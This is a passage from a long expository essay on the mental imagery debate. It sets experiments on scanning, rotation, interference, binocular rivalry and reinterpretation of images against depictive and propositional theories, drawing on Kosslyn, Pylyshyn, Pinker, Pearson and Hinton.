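The estimates mostly followed this rule. In five experiments, the correlation between size and distance ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. The angle was roughly constant when people imagined pictures they had been shown, but when they imagined animals from their names alone, it was sometimes smaller for larger animals. Kosslyn obtained similar angles by timing people as they scanned the longest line they could picture, and by asking them to show the size of an image with their hands.

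The depictive explanation is that the image has reached the edge of its medium. Kosslyn admitted that the limit could equally belong to the "mind's eye" that inspects the image, since the experiments could not tell the two apart. A propositional theory can explain the estimates without either limit, provided people know roughly how large a mouse and an elephant are and that large things fill one's view from farther away. Since the experimenters also introduced the idea of overflow themselves, these results are weaker evidence than the scanning times.

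### Scanning by blind participants

Kosslyn and colleagues presumed in 1978 that the display for mental images also represents input from the eyes. *The role of vision in "visual imagery" experiments* (Kerr, 1983) reported that people blind from birth performed like sighted people in mental scanning. The blind participants could not have been scanning a record of how something looked. This result, like the one for rotation by touch, counts against a purely visual medium but not against a depictive one. A network of propositions that specifies distances can also explain it.

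*Drawing as a tool for investigating the nature of imagery representations* cites two later studies that also found this effect in blind people. According to *Spatial Knowledge via Auditory Information for Blind Individuals*, scanning times increased with distance after people heard a description of a layout, whether they were sighted, had lost their sight later in life or had been blind from birth. This shows that people can use words alone to build a representation that preserves distances, so the format of the information they receive does not determine the format in which they store it.

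Researchers still disagree about the format of mental images. According to *Missing images*, it is unresolved whether people blind from birth rely on propositional representations or on something more like vision. Scanning times are unlikely to settle this, since longer distances would take longer to scan in either a depictive medium or a network with distances marked on it.

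## Tacit knowledge and experimenter expectations as rival explanations

Participants in scanning experiments could take longer over longer distances without having an inner medium that slows them down. Critics suggested two explanations, which researchers have often confused. Participants may guess which result the experimenter wants and supply it. Alternatively, as Pylyshyn argued in *The Imagery Debate* (1981), they may understand the task as a request to simulate looking across a real map, which they know takes longer over longer distances.

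Pylyshyn compares this to imagining a pianist playing the Minute Waltz. The imagined performance should take about a minute, and someone who finishes in ten seconds has not imagined it properly. The duration reflects what the person already knows about the piece, without any hint from an experimenter, and is not evidence about the format in which people store music.

### Knowledge that people cannot state

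Much of the knowledge that goes into such simulations is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it. The psychologist Ian Howard dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by poking a rod through a hole. Their timing showed that they wrongly expected the rings to fall at a constant speed and heavier rings to fall faster. Pylyshyn thinks an imagined ball would probably fall in the same mistaken way, which would be hard to explain if the imagery system had the real laws of physics built in.

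The psychologist Martha Farah objected that people are unlikely to know how their visual system works. Pylyshyn replied that they only need to know what seeing is like. For example, Finke and Kosslyn found in 1980 that imagined objects become harder to tell apart towards the edge of the imagined view, much as real ones do. People could reproduce this result just by remembering roughly how far to the side things can be before they blur together. For scanning, they must also be able to produce delays proportional to a distance, and Pylyshyn cites evidence that they can.

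The tacit knowledge explanation accounts for many results, perhaps too many. If imagining something means simulating what it would be like to see it, then imagery should match vision wherever people know the relevant fact about vision. A depictive theory in which imagery and vision use the same medium predicts many of the same matches. The two explanations therefore make different predictions mainly where people have false beliefs about seeing, or none, and where changing their beliefs changes the result.

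### Cognitive penetrability as a test

Pylyshyn proposed cognitive penetrability as a way to tell effects of the mind's functional architecture from effects of tacit knowledge. An effect is cognitively penetrable if it changes with a person's beliefs or goals in a way that makes sense given their content. Beliefs do not directly change the functional architecture, so a penetrable effect must come at least partly from something else. The definition requires the change to make sense because beliefs can also alter the architecture indirectly. For example, someone may decide to take a drug that affects their memory, but the drug's effect does not follow logically from their reasons for taking it.

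In one of his examples, people imagine a yellow filter and a blue filter sliding over each other in front of a white wall. Kosslyn had argued that the color they see in the overlap comes from the imagery medium. Real filters would let green light through, but people who don't know how filters combine generally get this wrong. People can also make the imagined overlap any color they like. If a lesson on color mixing changes what people imagine, the color comes from their knowledge.

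The test is informative only if new information changes the effect. If the effect stays the same, it may still depend on beliefs, because people often keep beliefs (and phobias) after learning that they are unfounded. The cause may also be something other than imagery. For example, people who watch a moving object and then recall where it stopped tend to place it too far along its path, and some of this error seems unaffected by what they know. Jennifer Freyd and Ronald Finke attributed the error to the imagery system. Pylyshyn thinks that at least part of it arises while people are watching the object, since there is evidence that people see moving objects ahead of where they really are.

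### Lights on a map

Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon applied the test to scanning by putting a map on a board with a light at each location. Participants could turn the lights on and off, and whenever one came on, another went off at the same moment. They then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the second light. The distance between the two lights made no difference to their response times.

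In another experiment, participants focused on one place on an imagined map, heard the name of a second, and gave the direction of the first place from the second as a time on a clock face. For example, the tower might be at two o'clock from the tree. The question seems to require attention to the second place, yet distance again had no effect. This is stronger evidence than the result from the island-map control group, because participants could not have answered from a list of names, which contains no directions.

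Critics complained that people obviously don't have to scan an image. Pylyshyn agreed, and wondered why anyone had then taken scanning times to reveal the nature of the mind. Kosslyn maintained in 1994 that people can control how fast they scan but can't eliminate the effect of distance on the time it takes to shift attention across an image. If that claim applies to every shift of attention, the lights experiment contradicts it. Kosslyn's 1979 model included an operation for jumping between places, so a depictive theory can accommodate the result. But Pylyshyn asks what is left for the medium to explain if people can scan, jump, speed up or turn back as they please.

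The experiments show only that people can choose whether to scan. They don't show that someone who scans at a steady speed can cross a long distance as quickly as a short one. In another of Pylyshyn's examples, how people look for a red car in a parking lot depends on their beliefs about its color and where they left it, but the mechanism that detects red is part of the architecture and does not depend on those beliefs. A medium with spatial extent could likewise be fixed but used in different ways for different tasks. The lights experiment therefore refutes the claim that people must scan between places on an image and weakens the inference from scanning times to spatial extent, but it does not prove that images have no spatial extent.

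In another experiment, described by the online course provider FutureLearn, participants all learned the same map, but some were told that two landmarks were 20 miles apart and others that they were 80 miles apart. Response times increased with the stated distance. This is a problem for the simple picture theory, because the stated distance should not matter if people simply move their attention across an inner copy of the map. Participants may have used the miles to simulate a longer journey, or they may have taken them as a clue to what the experimenter was looking for. The study doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

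Pylyshyn also doubts that attention moves smoothly across an image even when people try to scan it. Many of his participants said they had not passed through the places in between. In his experiments with Jonathan Cohen, people were poor at judging where an imagined moving object was at a given moment when nothing was visible along its path. This evidence is suggestive at best, because an imagined object could pass through positions that people are unable to report.

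### Experimenters who expect a result

The other objection concerns demand characteristics, which the psychologist Martin Orne defined in 1962 as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". These include campus rumors, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Orne argued that most participants want to help and will try to produce the result they think the experimenter hopes for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Demand Characteristics in Imagery Experiments* points out that this matters more for some experiments than for others. A wish to please the experimenter can easily affect when participants press a button to report that they have finished scanning, but it will not improve their memory.

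Intons-Peterson tested the effect of experimenters' expectations in 1983 with three imagery tasks: scanning a map, mental rotation, and measuring the visual angle of the mind's eye. Participants did each task once with mental images and once with visible stimuli. The assistants who ran the sessions did not know the study's real purpose. Intons-Peterson had led half of them to expect better performance with images and the other half with visible stimuli. The assistants read instructions from identical scripts and were told not to reveal what they expected, but participants still did better in whichever condition their assistant expected them to. Videotapes of the sessions eventually showed that this was because the assistants had read the instructions for that condition more slowly and clearly.

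Kosslyn and Jolicoeur (1985), in *Is time to scan visual images due to demand characteristics?*, defended the scanning results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they pointed out that response times in Intons-Peterson's scanning task still increased linearly with distance, whatever the assistants expected. The effect of angle on rotation times also remained. But the assistants had expectations about which condition would go better, not about distance or angle, so Intons-Peterson's experiment could not show whether expectations about distance can produce a scanning effect. It does give good reason to distrust small differences between imagery and perception.

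According to the encyclopedia, Charles Richman and various collaborators also showed, in papers from 1979 to 1985, that demand characteristics can markedly affect scanning results. Kosslyn often tried to control for this by interviewing participants afterwards and excluding those who had guessed the hypothesis. Orne had already warned that such interviews are imperfect. A vague hunch may influence how people respond without being clear enough for them to report, and participants who want to be helpful may play down how much they guessed.

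### Asking people to predict the times

If participants are supplying the expected result, they must be able to work out what it is. Mitchell and Richman tested this in 1980 by telling people what a typical scanning experiment varied and measured, and these people correctly guessed how the two were related. But *Mental extrapolation in patterns constructed from memory* (Pinker, Choate and Finke, 1984) points out that real participants don't get this information, and without it they are unlikely to guess what the experiment is for. Mitchell and Richman's participants also predicted scanning rates that were wrong by a factor of about ten.

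These predictions show only that a demand explanation is possible. When people predict the results wrongly, that counts against the demand objection, because nobody can deliberately produce a pattern they don't expect. It counts less against tacit knowledge. Speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and people may likewise be able to reproduce the timing of an event without being able to describe it on a questionnaire. But anyone who explains an unpredicted result this way needs other evidence that people have the knowledge. Pylyshyn accepts a version of this requirement. He counts something as knowledge only if people can use it in reasoning and it also affects what they do outside one narrow task.

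### Scanning that nobody asked for

Finke and Pinker avoided both problems by never asking anyone to scan. In experiments published in 1982 and 1983, people saw a few dots for several seconds, then a blank field, and then an arrow in an unpredictable place. They had to decide as fast as possible whether the arrow pointed to where any of the dots had been. The instructions did not mention images, scanning or movement. Response times still rose linearly with the distance from the arrow to the dot, and participants said they had scanned along an imaginary line from the arrow.

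The 1984 study by Pinker and colleagues repeated this with 45 students who knew only that the experiment was about visual memory. The arrow appeared immediately, 2 seconds or 10 seconds after the dots disappeared, at a distance of 0 to 12 centimeters from the dot it pointed to. For distances of 1.5 centimeters or more, the average response time T in milliseconds was close to

T = 1,011 + 19.4d

where d is the distance in centimeters. That gives about 1,127 milliseconds for a dot 6 centimeters away and 1,244 for one 12 centimeters away. The slope did not differ reliably between the three delays, so scanning doesn't seem to require a trace of the dots that fades within a few seconds.

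When the arrow's tip was right where the dot had been, however, people were unusually slow, and they wrongly answered "no" 37% of the time, compared with about 8% for distances of 3 centimeters or more. Pinker and colleagues explain this by the limits of memory for position. If people misremember a dot's position by a distance e at right angles to the arrow's line, it will seem to lie off that line by an angle of

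arctan(e / d)

An error of 0.64 centimeters in locating a dot changes its direction by about 9.5° if the dot is 3.8 centimeters away, but by only about 5° if it is twice as far. At very short distances, a small error can therefore make the arrow seem to miss the dot. Longer delays should make this worse, and for dots 1.5 centimeters away, the error rate rose from 8% with no delay to 30% after 10 seconds.

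The experimenters then described the task to 48 other students and asked them to predict the times and errors, giving them the highest and lowest values from the real experiment as a guide. The students correctly predicted that times would increase linearly with distance, but not that people would be slow at zero distance. They also expected more errors at longer distances, but errors were most common at the shortest ones. Many reached their predicted times through painstaking calculations that the original participants could not have done in a second. Pinker and colleagues also cite *Tacit knowledge and the effect of pattern configuration on mental scanning* (Reed, Hock and Lockhead, 1983) as showing that people fail to predict scanning times.

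Pylyshyn was not persuaded, because response times can have more than one cause. He suggested that a separate mechanism, perhaps the crowding of attention in the display, slowed responses at short distances, while tacit knowledge still explained the linear increase. This is a reasonable reply. Pinker and colleagues themselves attribute the slow responses to imprecise memory for position, and a list of approximate coordinates would be imprecise in the same way. The failed predictions make it very unlikely that participants were faking the results, but they do not show that the dots were stored in a picture-like format.

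### Why scan if you don't have to?

Pylyshyn had another explanation available, that people simulate physical events out of habit even when nobody asks them to. Pinker and colleagues admit that their results cannot directly refute this. But they argue that the explanation is circular unless it can say why people would develop such a habit, since there are more direct ways to do the task. If an arrow is at (xₐ, yₐ) and a dot at (x_d, y_d), the direction from one to the other is

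arctan[(y_d − yₐ) / (x_d − xₐ)]

and one need only compare this with the direction of the arrow. From an arrow at (2, 3), for instance, dots at (5, 6) and (8, 9) both lie at 45°, and the calculation is no longer for the farther one. A mind that worked this way would show no effect of distance.

People do seem to use a more direct method when they can. When Finke and Pinker showed participants in advance where the arrow would appear, distance no longer affected response times. Pinker and colleagues think these participants had already worked out the direction of each dot from that spot and only had to compare the arrow with those directions. On their account, participants who didn't know the location had to move their attention along the arrow's line in small steps until it reached a dot or left the pattern. This result is a problem for the habit explanation, which doesn't account for the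 habit disappearing when people know the location beforehand. It is less of a problem for propositional theories in general, because stepping along a line might also be easier for a propositional system than calculating an angle.

Pylyshyn objects that extending an imaginary line could not solve the problem. On paper, a person can extend a line and see whether it hits the dot. An imagined line gets longer only in that the person thinks of it as longer, so they must judge whether it hits the dot some other way. He believes that people imagine doing what would work on paper. If so, he still has to explain how they get the right answer, which a depictive theory at least tries to do.

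He suspects a simpler explanation for the original experiments. The arrow was visible, so people could judge by eye whether it lined up with a remembered position on the screen. *Mental Imagery – Eyes Open and Shut* supports this suspicion. It notes that studies have consistently found faster scanning when people attend to a visible scene with their eyes open, and it attributes this to attention moving across the scene itself.

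Pinker and colleagues had tried to exclude this possibility by having 16 students do the task with their eyes closed. The students memorized three dots, learned a coordinate grid, and then heard each arrow described by a clock direction and two coordinates, such as "2 o'clock, 3, 7". Response times rose with distance over the three longest distances, but the shortest distance took longer than the middle two. The students also took around six seconds to answer and missed 24% of the arrows that pointed at a dot. The experimenters attributed this to the difficulty of turning numbers into positions. Pylyshyn thinks times this long are hard to interpret as scanning. The result suggests that people can scan without being told to and without anything to look at, but it is much less tidy than the results with a visible arrow.

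Individual differences offer another way to test for tacit knowledge. Borst and Kosslyn found that rates of scanning across visible patterns were highly correlated with rates of scanning across mental images. General knowledge that longer distances take longer to scan would not produce this correlation by itself. People would also have to know how fast they scan, or have a general tendency to be quick or slow. A shared mechanism is a simpler explanation, though it could use either a depictive or a propositional format.

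### Rotation and paper folding

In 1981 Pylyshyn argued that changes to the instructions or the task can critically affect both mental rotation and scanning. He limits this claim in *Seeing and Visualizing*, where he concedes that the linear effect of angle is robust when people compare two figures to decide whether they are the same or mirror images. He also accepts that this effect does not appear to be cognitively penetrable, so simple tacit knowledge can't explain it.

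In a 1979 experiment, Pylyshyn asked people whether a tilted shape was part of another figure. They took longer at larger angles, but the extra time per degree depended on whether the shape formed a natural part of the figure. That should not happen if people first rotate the whole figure rigidly and then make the comparison. He suggests that people work in small steps because a small turn changes little about which edges are visible and how the parts connect, and so puts less strain on working memory. The limit on working memory would belong to the cognitive architecture, but it would apply to descriptions as well as pictures, so proposing it is not a concession about format.

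In 1972, Roger Shepard and Christine Feng showed people drawings of unfolded paper and asked whether two arrows on the paper would meet once it was folded. People took longer when this required more folds. Pylyshyn suggests that this result reflects how people's knowledge is organized rather than what they know about timing. To find the fourth letter after M, most people have to go through N, O and P, because they learned the alphabet as a sequence. Similarly, they may know what a single fold does and have to apply that knowledge once for each fold. If so, people who memorize the results of common double folds should no longer need extra time for the second fold, but Shepard and Feng did not test this.

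## Interference between imagining and perceiving

Interference experiments test whether imagining one thing and perceiving another at the same time impair each other, whereas scanning and rotation experiments measure how long people take to do something with a mental image. If imagining a sight impairs seeing more than hearing, and imagining a sound impairs hearing more than seeing, general distraction can't explain both results. The two visual activities must share something, whether a mechanism, a store or just a set of concepts.

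Tacit knowledge is a less likely explanation for interference than for scanning. People who know what looking at a tree is like can take the right amount of time to imagine looking at one, but that knowledge would not by itself make them miss a faint light.

### Mistaking a picture for an image

In 1910, the psychologist Cheves Perky asked people to look at a screen and imagine objects on it, such as a tomato or a banana. Without telling them, the experimenters projected a faint picture of the object onto the screen and slowly made it brighter, until anyone who was not imagining something could see it. Participants generally mistook the picture for their own mental image. Some were surprised that their banana was standing upright when they had meant to imagine it lying down.

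Pylyshyn notes that other researchers have disputed whether people confuse faint sights with images. Even if they do, the result has two possible explanations. Imagining a banana may have made people worse at detecting the picture, or they may have detected it perfectly well but mistaken it for something they imagined.

### Block letters and sentences

Lee Brooks published the best-known interference experiment in 1968. In one task, people remembered a block letter such as F and mentally traced its outline, answering "yes" for each corner at the very top or bottom of the letter and "no" for those in between. In the other, they remembered a sentence and went through it word by word, answering "yes" for each noun and "no" for the rest. They answered either by speaking or by pointing to a Y or an N in a column of printed letters, which were staggered so that people had to look for them.

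With the block letter, people needed about 28 seconds when they pointed and 11 when they spoke. With the sentence, they needed about 10 seconds when they pointed and 14 when they spoke. Pointing therefore interfered with remembering a shape and speaking interfered with remembering words, a pattern that would not appear if pointing were simply the harder way to answer.

The experiment does not show whether the shared resource is visual. People must see the right letter to point at it, but they must also keep track of where things are, and people blind from birth can do that too.

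Pylyshyn argues that the two tasks may share only concepts. Thoughts about seen and imagined patterns both involve concepts like "right angle" and "parallel to", so the tasks could interfere when they need the same concepts at the same time, even if all thought has a single format. In a version of the experiment that he describes, people list the left and right turns around the letter. Once they have chosen the word "left", saying it no longer requires a spatial concept, but pointing left does.

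### Sensitivity and response bias

In experiments published in 1969 and 1970, Sydney Segal and Vincent Fusella asked people to detect faint visual or auditory signals while imagining sights or sounds. Imagining a sight interfered more with detecting visual signals, and imagining a sound interfered more with detecting auditory ones. These results are harder to explain as competition between the two tasks over a shared conceptual vocabulary, because noticing a faint signal takes very little conceptual description.

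People who are imagining something might report fewer signals because they detect fewer, or because they have become more cautious about saying that they saw one. Signal detection theory separates these by also counting false alarms, in which a person reports a signal that was not there. If H is the proportion of signals a person reports and F is the proportion of signal-free trials with a false alarm, the person's sensitivity is

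d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

Suppose someone normally reports 84% of faint lights and gives false alarms on 16% of the trials without a light. Their sensitivity, the z-score of the first rate minus the z-score of the second, is 1 − (−1) = 2. While imagining a tree, they report only 69% of the lights. If their false alarms rise to 31%, their sensitivity falls to 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, so they are worse at telling a light from no light. If their false alarms instead fall to 7%, their sensitivity is still 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, so they can tell a light from no light as well as before but are less willing to report one.

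Segal and Fusella found that imagery affected both sensitivity and response bias. They concluded that people confuse the image, an internal signal, with the external signal. Pylyshyn accepts this conclusion but denies that it requires a shared mechanism, since representations with similar content could be confused in any format.

### When imagining helps

Imagining something can also make it easier to see. In 1985, Martha Farah had people imagine an H or a T on a screen, where two squares then flashed one after the other. One square contained a faint H or T, and people had to say which one. They were more accurate when the letter matched the one they were imagining. A general readiness to report letters can't explain this, because people had the same image in mind for both squares, so such a readiness would not favor the correct one.

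The content of the image probably explains part of the difference from Segal and Fusella's results. Their participants imagined things unrelated to the signal, and those images could only compete with it. An image that matches a weak signal may add to it or help people know where to look for it.

The effect of imagery on perception also depends on strength and timing. Pace and colleagues (2023), in *Different mechanisms for supporting mental imagery and perceptual representations*, note that showing people a weak pattern helps them see it later, while a strong pattern tires the neurons that respond to it and makes it harder to see. If a mental image works like a weak pattern, it should help. *Between-subject variability in the influence of mental imagery on conscious perception* describes this contrast in studies that present a different picture to each eye. People are more likely to see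 one of the pictures if they imagined it beforehand, and less likely if they saw it beforehand.

This can't be the whole explanation, because imagined motion has had both effects. *Spiking the Mind* (Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson, 2026) lists a 2010 study in which people who had imagined movement in one direction were then biased towards seeing dots move the other way. In a 2017 study with competing patterns, people were more likely to see the direction they had imagined. Koenig-Robert and colleagues suggest that the two tests measure different stages of vision. In their account, imagery excites neurons at later stages, which then tire, but at early stages it mostly suppresses the competitors of the imagined pattern. This hypothesis would reconcile the two studies.

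People may also differ in how much their images interfere with sight. Schwarzkopf, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Vividness of mental imagery reflects a broad range of internally generated visual experiences*, point out that many experiments assume people see their images in front of them. They cite a survey in which, with their eyes open, 42% of people located their images inside their heads and 41% in the outside world. If only the second group can lay an image over a real display, an average across both groups may not describe the interference in either group.

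Attention is a more serious problem for inferring a shared mechanism. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer or shorter depending on which way the arrowheads at its ends point. A 1981 study found that imagined arrowheads also produce the illusion. However, Pylyshyn cites another study in which both kinds of arrowheads were visible and people experienced the illusion that matched the kind they attended to. Imagining arrowheads may therefore produce the illusion just by directing attention to where they would be. Attention could also explain Farah's result, since someone who imagines an H may attend to where its strokes would fall.

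### Imagining before seeing

*The Functional Impact of Mental Imagery on Conscious Perception* (Pearson, Clifford and Tong, 2008) separated imagery from attention to the test pattern by having people finish imagining before the pattern appeared. It used binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different pattern and people usually see one pattern at a time instead of a mixture. Every 10.75 seconds, the left eye was briefly shown green vertical stripes and the right eye red horizontal ones. People saw the same pattern as the last time on about 80% of presentations when they did nothing in between, and significantly less often when they spent the interval imagining the other pattern.

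Faint real stripes had a similar effect, which was strongest at about 40% of the brightness of the rival patterns. Both effects grew as the time people spent imagining or viewing the stripes increased from 1 to 15 seconds. Both also persisted after a difficult five-second letter task, which kept people from holding the image in mind until the test.

Pearson and colleagues then compared imagining with attending to one of two overlapping patterns. Attention had its full effect after one second and worked equally well against a dark or a bright background. Imagery took longer and had no detectable effect when the background was as bright as the patterns. Pylyshyn's appeal to shared concepts does not easily explain this result, because a blank lit screen contains no stripes or angles to interfere with the imagined ones. The result would be expected if light entering the eyes disturbs something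 that imagery also uses.

The effect also depended on orientation and location. People saw the imagined pattern 74% of the time when the test stripes had the same orientation, compared with 50% by chance, and less often the further the stripes were tilted from that orientation. Imagining the pattern in a different place had no effect. However, each of the main experiments had only four to seven participants.

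### Ruling out biased reports

Participants in these experiments reported what they saw, so when they were unsure they might have named the pattern they had just imagined. Pearson and colleagues checked this with mock displays without real rivalry, and imagining had no effect on those reports. Monzel, Scholz and colleagues (2025), in *Why indecisive trials matter*, also found no bias when 111 people viewed mock displays. But these displays were entirely red or entirely blue, which left people little reason to guess, and each person saw only four or five of them.

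Better evidence comes from tests that don't rely on what people say they saw. *Objective priming from pre-imagining inputs before binocular rivalry presentations* (Bouyer, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people detected small probes embedded in the rival patterns. Imagining a pattern beforehand affected their sensitivity to the probes, and the effect was larger on trials when the image was more vivid than usual. But people who reported more vivid imagery overall did not show a larger effect. When Monzel and colleagues pooled earlier studies, they found a correlation of 0.29 between vividness and the rivalry effect, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation between people. The two groups disagree about whether rivalry can measure the strength of an individual's imagery, but both accept that imagining influences what people see.

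Verebélyi, Welker and colleagues (2026), in *Mental imagery modulates bistable perception in a modality-specific manner*, tracked people's eyes instead of asking them what they saw. They showed one eye stripes moving left and the other eye stripes moving right. The eyes involuntarily follow whichever motion a person currently sees, so an eye tracker can record it. After imagining leftward motion, people saw leftward motion first on 54% of trials, and after imagining rightward motion, they saw rightward motion first on 58%. Watching real motion had the opposite and larger effect. People then saw the same direction first on only 23% of trials for leftward motion and 43% for rightward.

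These percentages are much closer to chance than the 74% from 2008, but they come from over 1,200 trials and do not depend on anyone's judgment. Verebélyi and colleagues also tried a version with sounds, where people imagined a repeating tone and then reported how they heard an ambiguous sequence. Imagining the tone made no difference. If participants had been trying to produce the expected result, they could have done so more easily in this version, which only required pressing a button.

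### A shared code need not be a depictive one

*Mental Imagery: Functional Mechanisms and Clinical Applications* (Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues, 2015) concludes that a visual image is a depictive representation that functions like a weak form of perception. The rivalry experiments are good evidence that imagery functions like weak perception, but they support the claim that images are depictive only if one assumes that perception itself uses a depictive representation.

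Imagery theorists often argued that people process imagined objects much as they process real ones, so both must have the same representation, and it must be picture-like. Anderson pointed out in 1978 that the last step does not follow. Propositional theorists also expected imagery and perception to share a representation, because they thought perception produces propositions too. Even Shepard had acknowledged, with Peter Podgorny, that this similarity in processing does not make either representation picture-like.

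Both propositional and depictive theories can explain the details of the rivalry results. Suppose vision represents the green stripes as a proposition specifying their color, their location and an angle of 90°. Imagining the stripes could activate the same proposition and give the matching pattern an advantage. That advantage could shrink as the difference between the imagined and seen angles grows, and disappear when the locations differ. A depictive theory explains the same results by assuming that imagined and seen stripes occupy the same part of an inner array. Each theory needs an added assumption about how one representation influences the next.

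People may not need an image to bias what they see. In *Neurodiversity in mental simulation*, Welker, Pető-Plaszkó and colleagues (2025) used the eye-movement test and, in one condition, asked people to think about a direction of motion without picturing it. This also made them more likely to see that direction. Some participants may have pictured the motion anyway, as those with very vivid imagery suggested. That is less likely for people who reported faint or no imagery, since they showed an effect of thinking about the direction but none of trying to imagine it. The evidence for this group is weak, with only 20 people in the thinking condition. If the result holds up, a bias in rivalry does not show that a person used a depictive representation, because an abstract thought can produce the same bias.

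The argument for depiction would be stronger if imagery shared an early stage of vision that represents things by their position in a map. Pylyshyn distinguishes such a stage from "vision" in the broad sense, which includes recognizing and reasoning about what one sees. The effects of orientation, location and background light suggest that imagery involves fairly early stages of the visual system, but they do not show how the representations there encode information.

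## Finding new patterns in mental images

If mental images are like pictures, people should be able to find things in them that they had not noticed before. Someone who draws a six-pointed star as two overlapping triangles can look at the drawing again and find parallelograms in it, though the description "two overlapping triangles, one upside down" doesn't include any. Experiments on such discoveries don't depend on response times, so participants can't produce the result by simulating a delay.

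*Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (Finke, Pinker and Farah, 1989) illustrates the difference between remembering a pattern and remembering only an interpretation of it. It describes two machines that view a checkerboard through video cameras. Each stores the scene as a grid of numbers, checks whether the checkers form an X, and records the answer. Once the board is gone, one machine erases its grid and the other keeps it. If someone then asks whether the checkers formed a tilted plus sign, only the second machine can find out. The question is whether human memory works more like the first machine or the second.

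An early experiment suggested that people store a pattern already divided into parts. In 1974 Stephen Reed showed people patterns such as a star made of two overlapping triangles, then asked whether a second shape had been part of the pattern. They easily recognized the triangles but rarely the parallelogram that the star also contained.

### The duck–rabbit

*Neither Pictures nor Propositions* describes a stricter test that Reisberg and Chambers, who wrote the paper, published in 1985. It used a well-known drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, with the duck's bill serving as the rabbit's ears. People unfamiliar with the drawing first practiced with other ambiguous figures. They then saw the drawing for five seconds, long enough to recognize one animal but not both. Next, they pictured it and tried to find the second animal, with hints such as looking at the "east corner" of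 the image. Finally, they drew the figure from memory and looked for the second animal in their own drawing.

None of the 15 participants found the second animal in their mental image, but all 15 found it in their drawing. The experimenters repeated the test with changed instructions and with two other reversible figures, a cube and a staircase. In total, participants succeeded on none of 55 attempts with a mental image and on 51 of 55 with a drawing. People who had never seen the original figure could also find both animals in the drawings.

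This is strong evidence against the view that a mental image is an inner drawing that people can re-examine. It is also evidence against the simplest descriptive view, in which memory contains only "a rabbit", because such a memory would not let someone draw a figure that strangers can see as a duck. People had stored the shape in some detail but could not find the other animal in it until they had drawn it.

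Reisberg and Chambers think that an image, like any thought, comes already understood, much as Pylyshyn had argued in 1973. That understanding includes which side is the top. To test this, they showed people a series of abstract shapes that included an outline of Texas lying on its side. One group rotated the image until the map was upright. Although they were told that it resembled a familiar geographic form, none of the 15 recognized it. Another group did not rotate the image but thought of its left side as the top, and 7 of 15 recognized Texas. The shape was the same for both groups, so the difference came from how people understood it. But those seven had stored the outline as an abstract shape, so people can also find something in an image that they did not put there.

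### A cube on its corner

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had reached a similar conclusion with a harder task in *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery* (1979). He asked people to imagine a wire cube on a table, then tip it until it stood on one corner with the opposite corner directly above. They held a fingertip about a foot above the table to mark the top corner and pointed to the others with their other hand.

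Hinton tried this on over twenty people, many of them vision researchers, and only one got it right. Most pointed to four corners, often in a horizontal square halfway up. But a cube has eight corners, so six remain. If the bottom corner has coordinates (0, 0, 0) along the cube's edges and the top corner has (1, 1, 1), the height of any corner, as a fraction of the total, is

h = (x + y + z) / 3

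Three corners have a single 1 among their coordinates and sit a third of the way up. The other three have two 1s and sit two thirds of the way up. The six corners form a zigzag ring.

Hinton's explanation is that an image contains a structural description, which divides an object into parts and specifies how the parts relate to one another and to directions such as top and bottom. People normally describe a cube as two squares joined by four uprights, which doesn't help much when the cube stands on a corner. They can also learn to see it as a tripod at the top, an upside-down tripod at the bottom and a zigzag ring between them. Each edge of the top tripod is parallel to two edges in the ring, but people who imagined the cube this way often thought that the tripod's edges were steeper.

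A few people solved the original task by imagining the cube as two horizontal diamonds, one above the other, and tipping the figure backward. They could then point to roughly the right places for the six corners but did not realize that the corners formed a zigzag. This is a problem for a simple picture theory, because a picture with the corners in the right places would also contain the zigzag.

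These were informal demonstrations, and an imagery theorist could reply that an image with twelve edges fades before anyone can inspect it. Complexity does matter, since people did better with only three of the edges, but it doesn't explain why the difficulty depends on how people divide up the same object. For example, the zigzag ring can look like a crown, with three triangular flaps rising from a triangular base. People who see it this way can easily imagine the flaps folding down. People who see the ring as a tilted rectangle with a flap on each side find the same movement extremely hard to imagine. On Hinton's account, the movement changes only the angle of the flaps in the first description, but it also changes the shapes of the parts in the second.

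### An umbrella from a D and a J

Finke and colleagues responded to the duck–rabbit result by having people build images from spoken instructions. Because participants never saw the finished pattern, they could not have noticed its second interpretation while looking at it.

In one item, participants imagined a capital D, rotated it 90° to the left, and placed a capital J at the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella, with the curve of the D as the canopy and the J as the handle. Participants had to guess the final object after each step, and nobody guessed the umbrella before adding the J. Across all six items, the only object anyone named early was an hourglass.

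The 12 participants' drawings showed that they had followed the instructions correctly on 48 of 72 trials, and on 23 of these they named the intended object from the image. In a previous experiment with different items, people named the object on 25 of the 43 trials on which they had assembled the pattern correctly, and on none of the 14 on which they had made serious errors. If they had been guessing from the instructions, errors in the image should have mattered less.

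These experiments refute the claim that an image contains only its original interpretation, since people could not have inferred a handle from the name "J". Chambers and Reisberg had suggested that people who seem to reinterpret an image actually replace it with another and notice that the two have the same form. Finke and colleagues replied that to do this, people would have had to pick an umbrella out of all possible objects. They would also need access to the geometry of both images to notice the common form, and that access is all that reinterpretation requires.

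But people might combine the parts by inference. Pylyshyn argues that recognizing the umbrella requires only an elementary inference from what "looks like an umbrella" means, namely a curved top with a vertical stroke below it. Suppose memory describes a D as a straight edge on the left and a curve on the right. A quarter turn to the left changes "left" to "bottom" and "right" to "top". Adding a J, described as a vertical line with a hook at its lower end, gives a curved top, a flat underside and a hooked stem, which matches a stored description of an umbrella. These steps don't require a picture. Researchers have since given similar assembly tasks to language models.

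The experiments therefore rule out descriptions that contain only names, but not structural descriptions that specify shapes. Patterns that cut across the original parts are a harder test of structural descriptions. For example, an X laid over an H contains an M, made from the uprights of the H and the upper half of the X. In another of the 1989 experiments, participants reported 159 new shapes, letters and objects from six such combinations. A description could produce the M, but only if it specified where the lines cross and allowed the pieces to be regrouped. Finke and colleagues think that Reed's participants did worse partly because his patterns had more lines, and parts of a complex image may fade before people can combine them.

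### Hints and verbal labels

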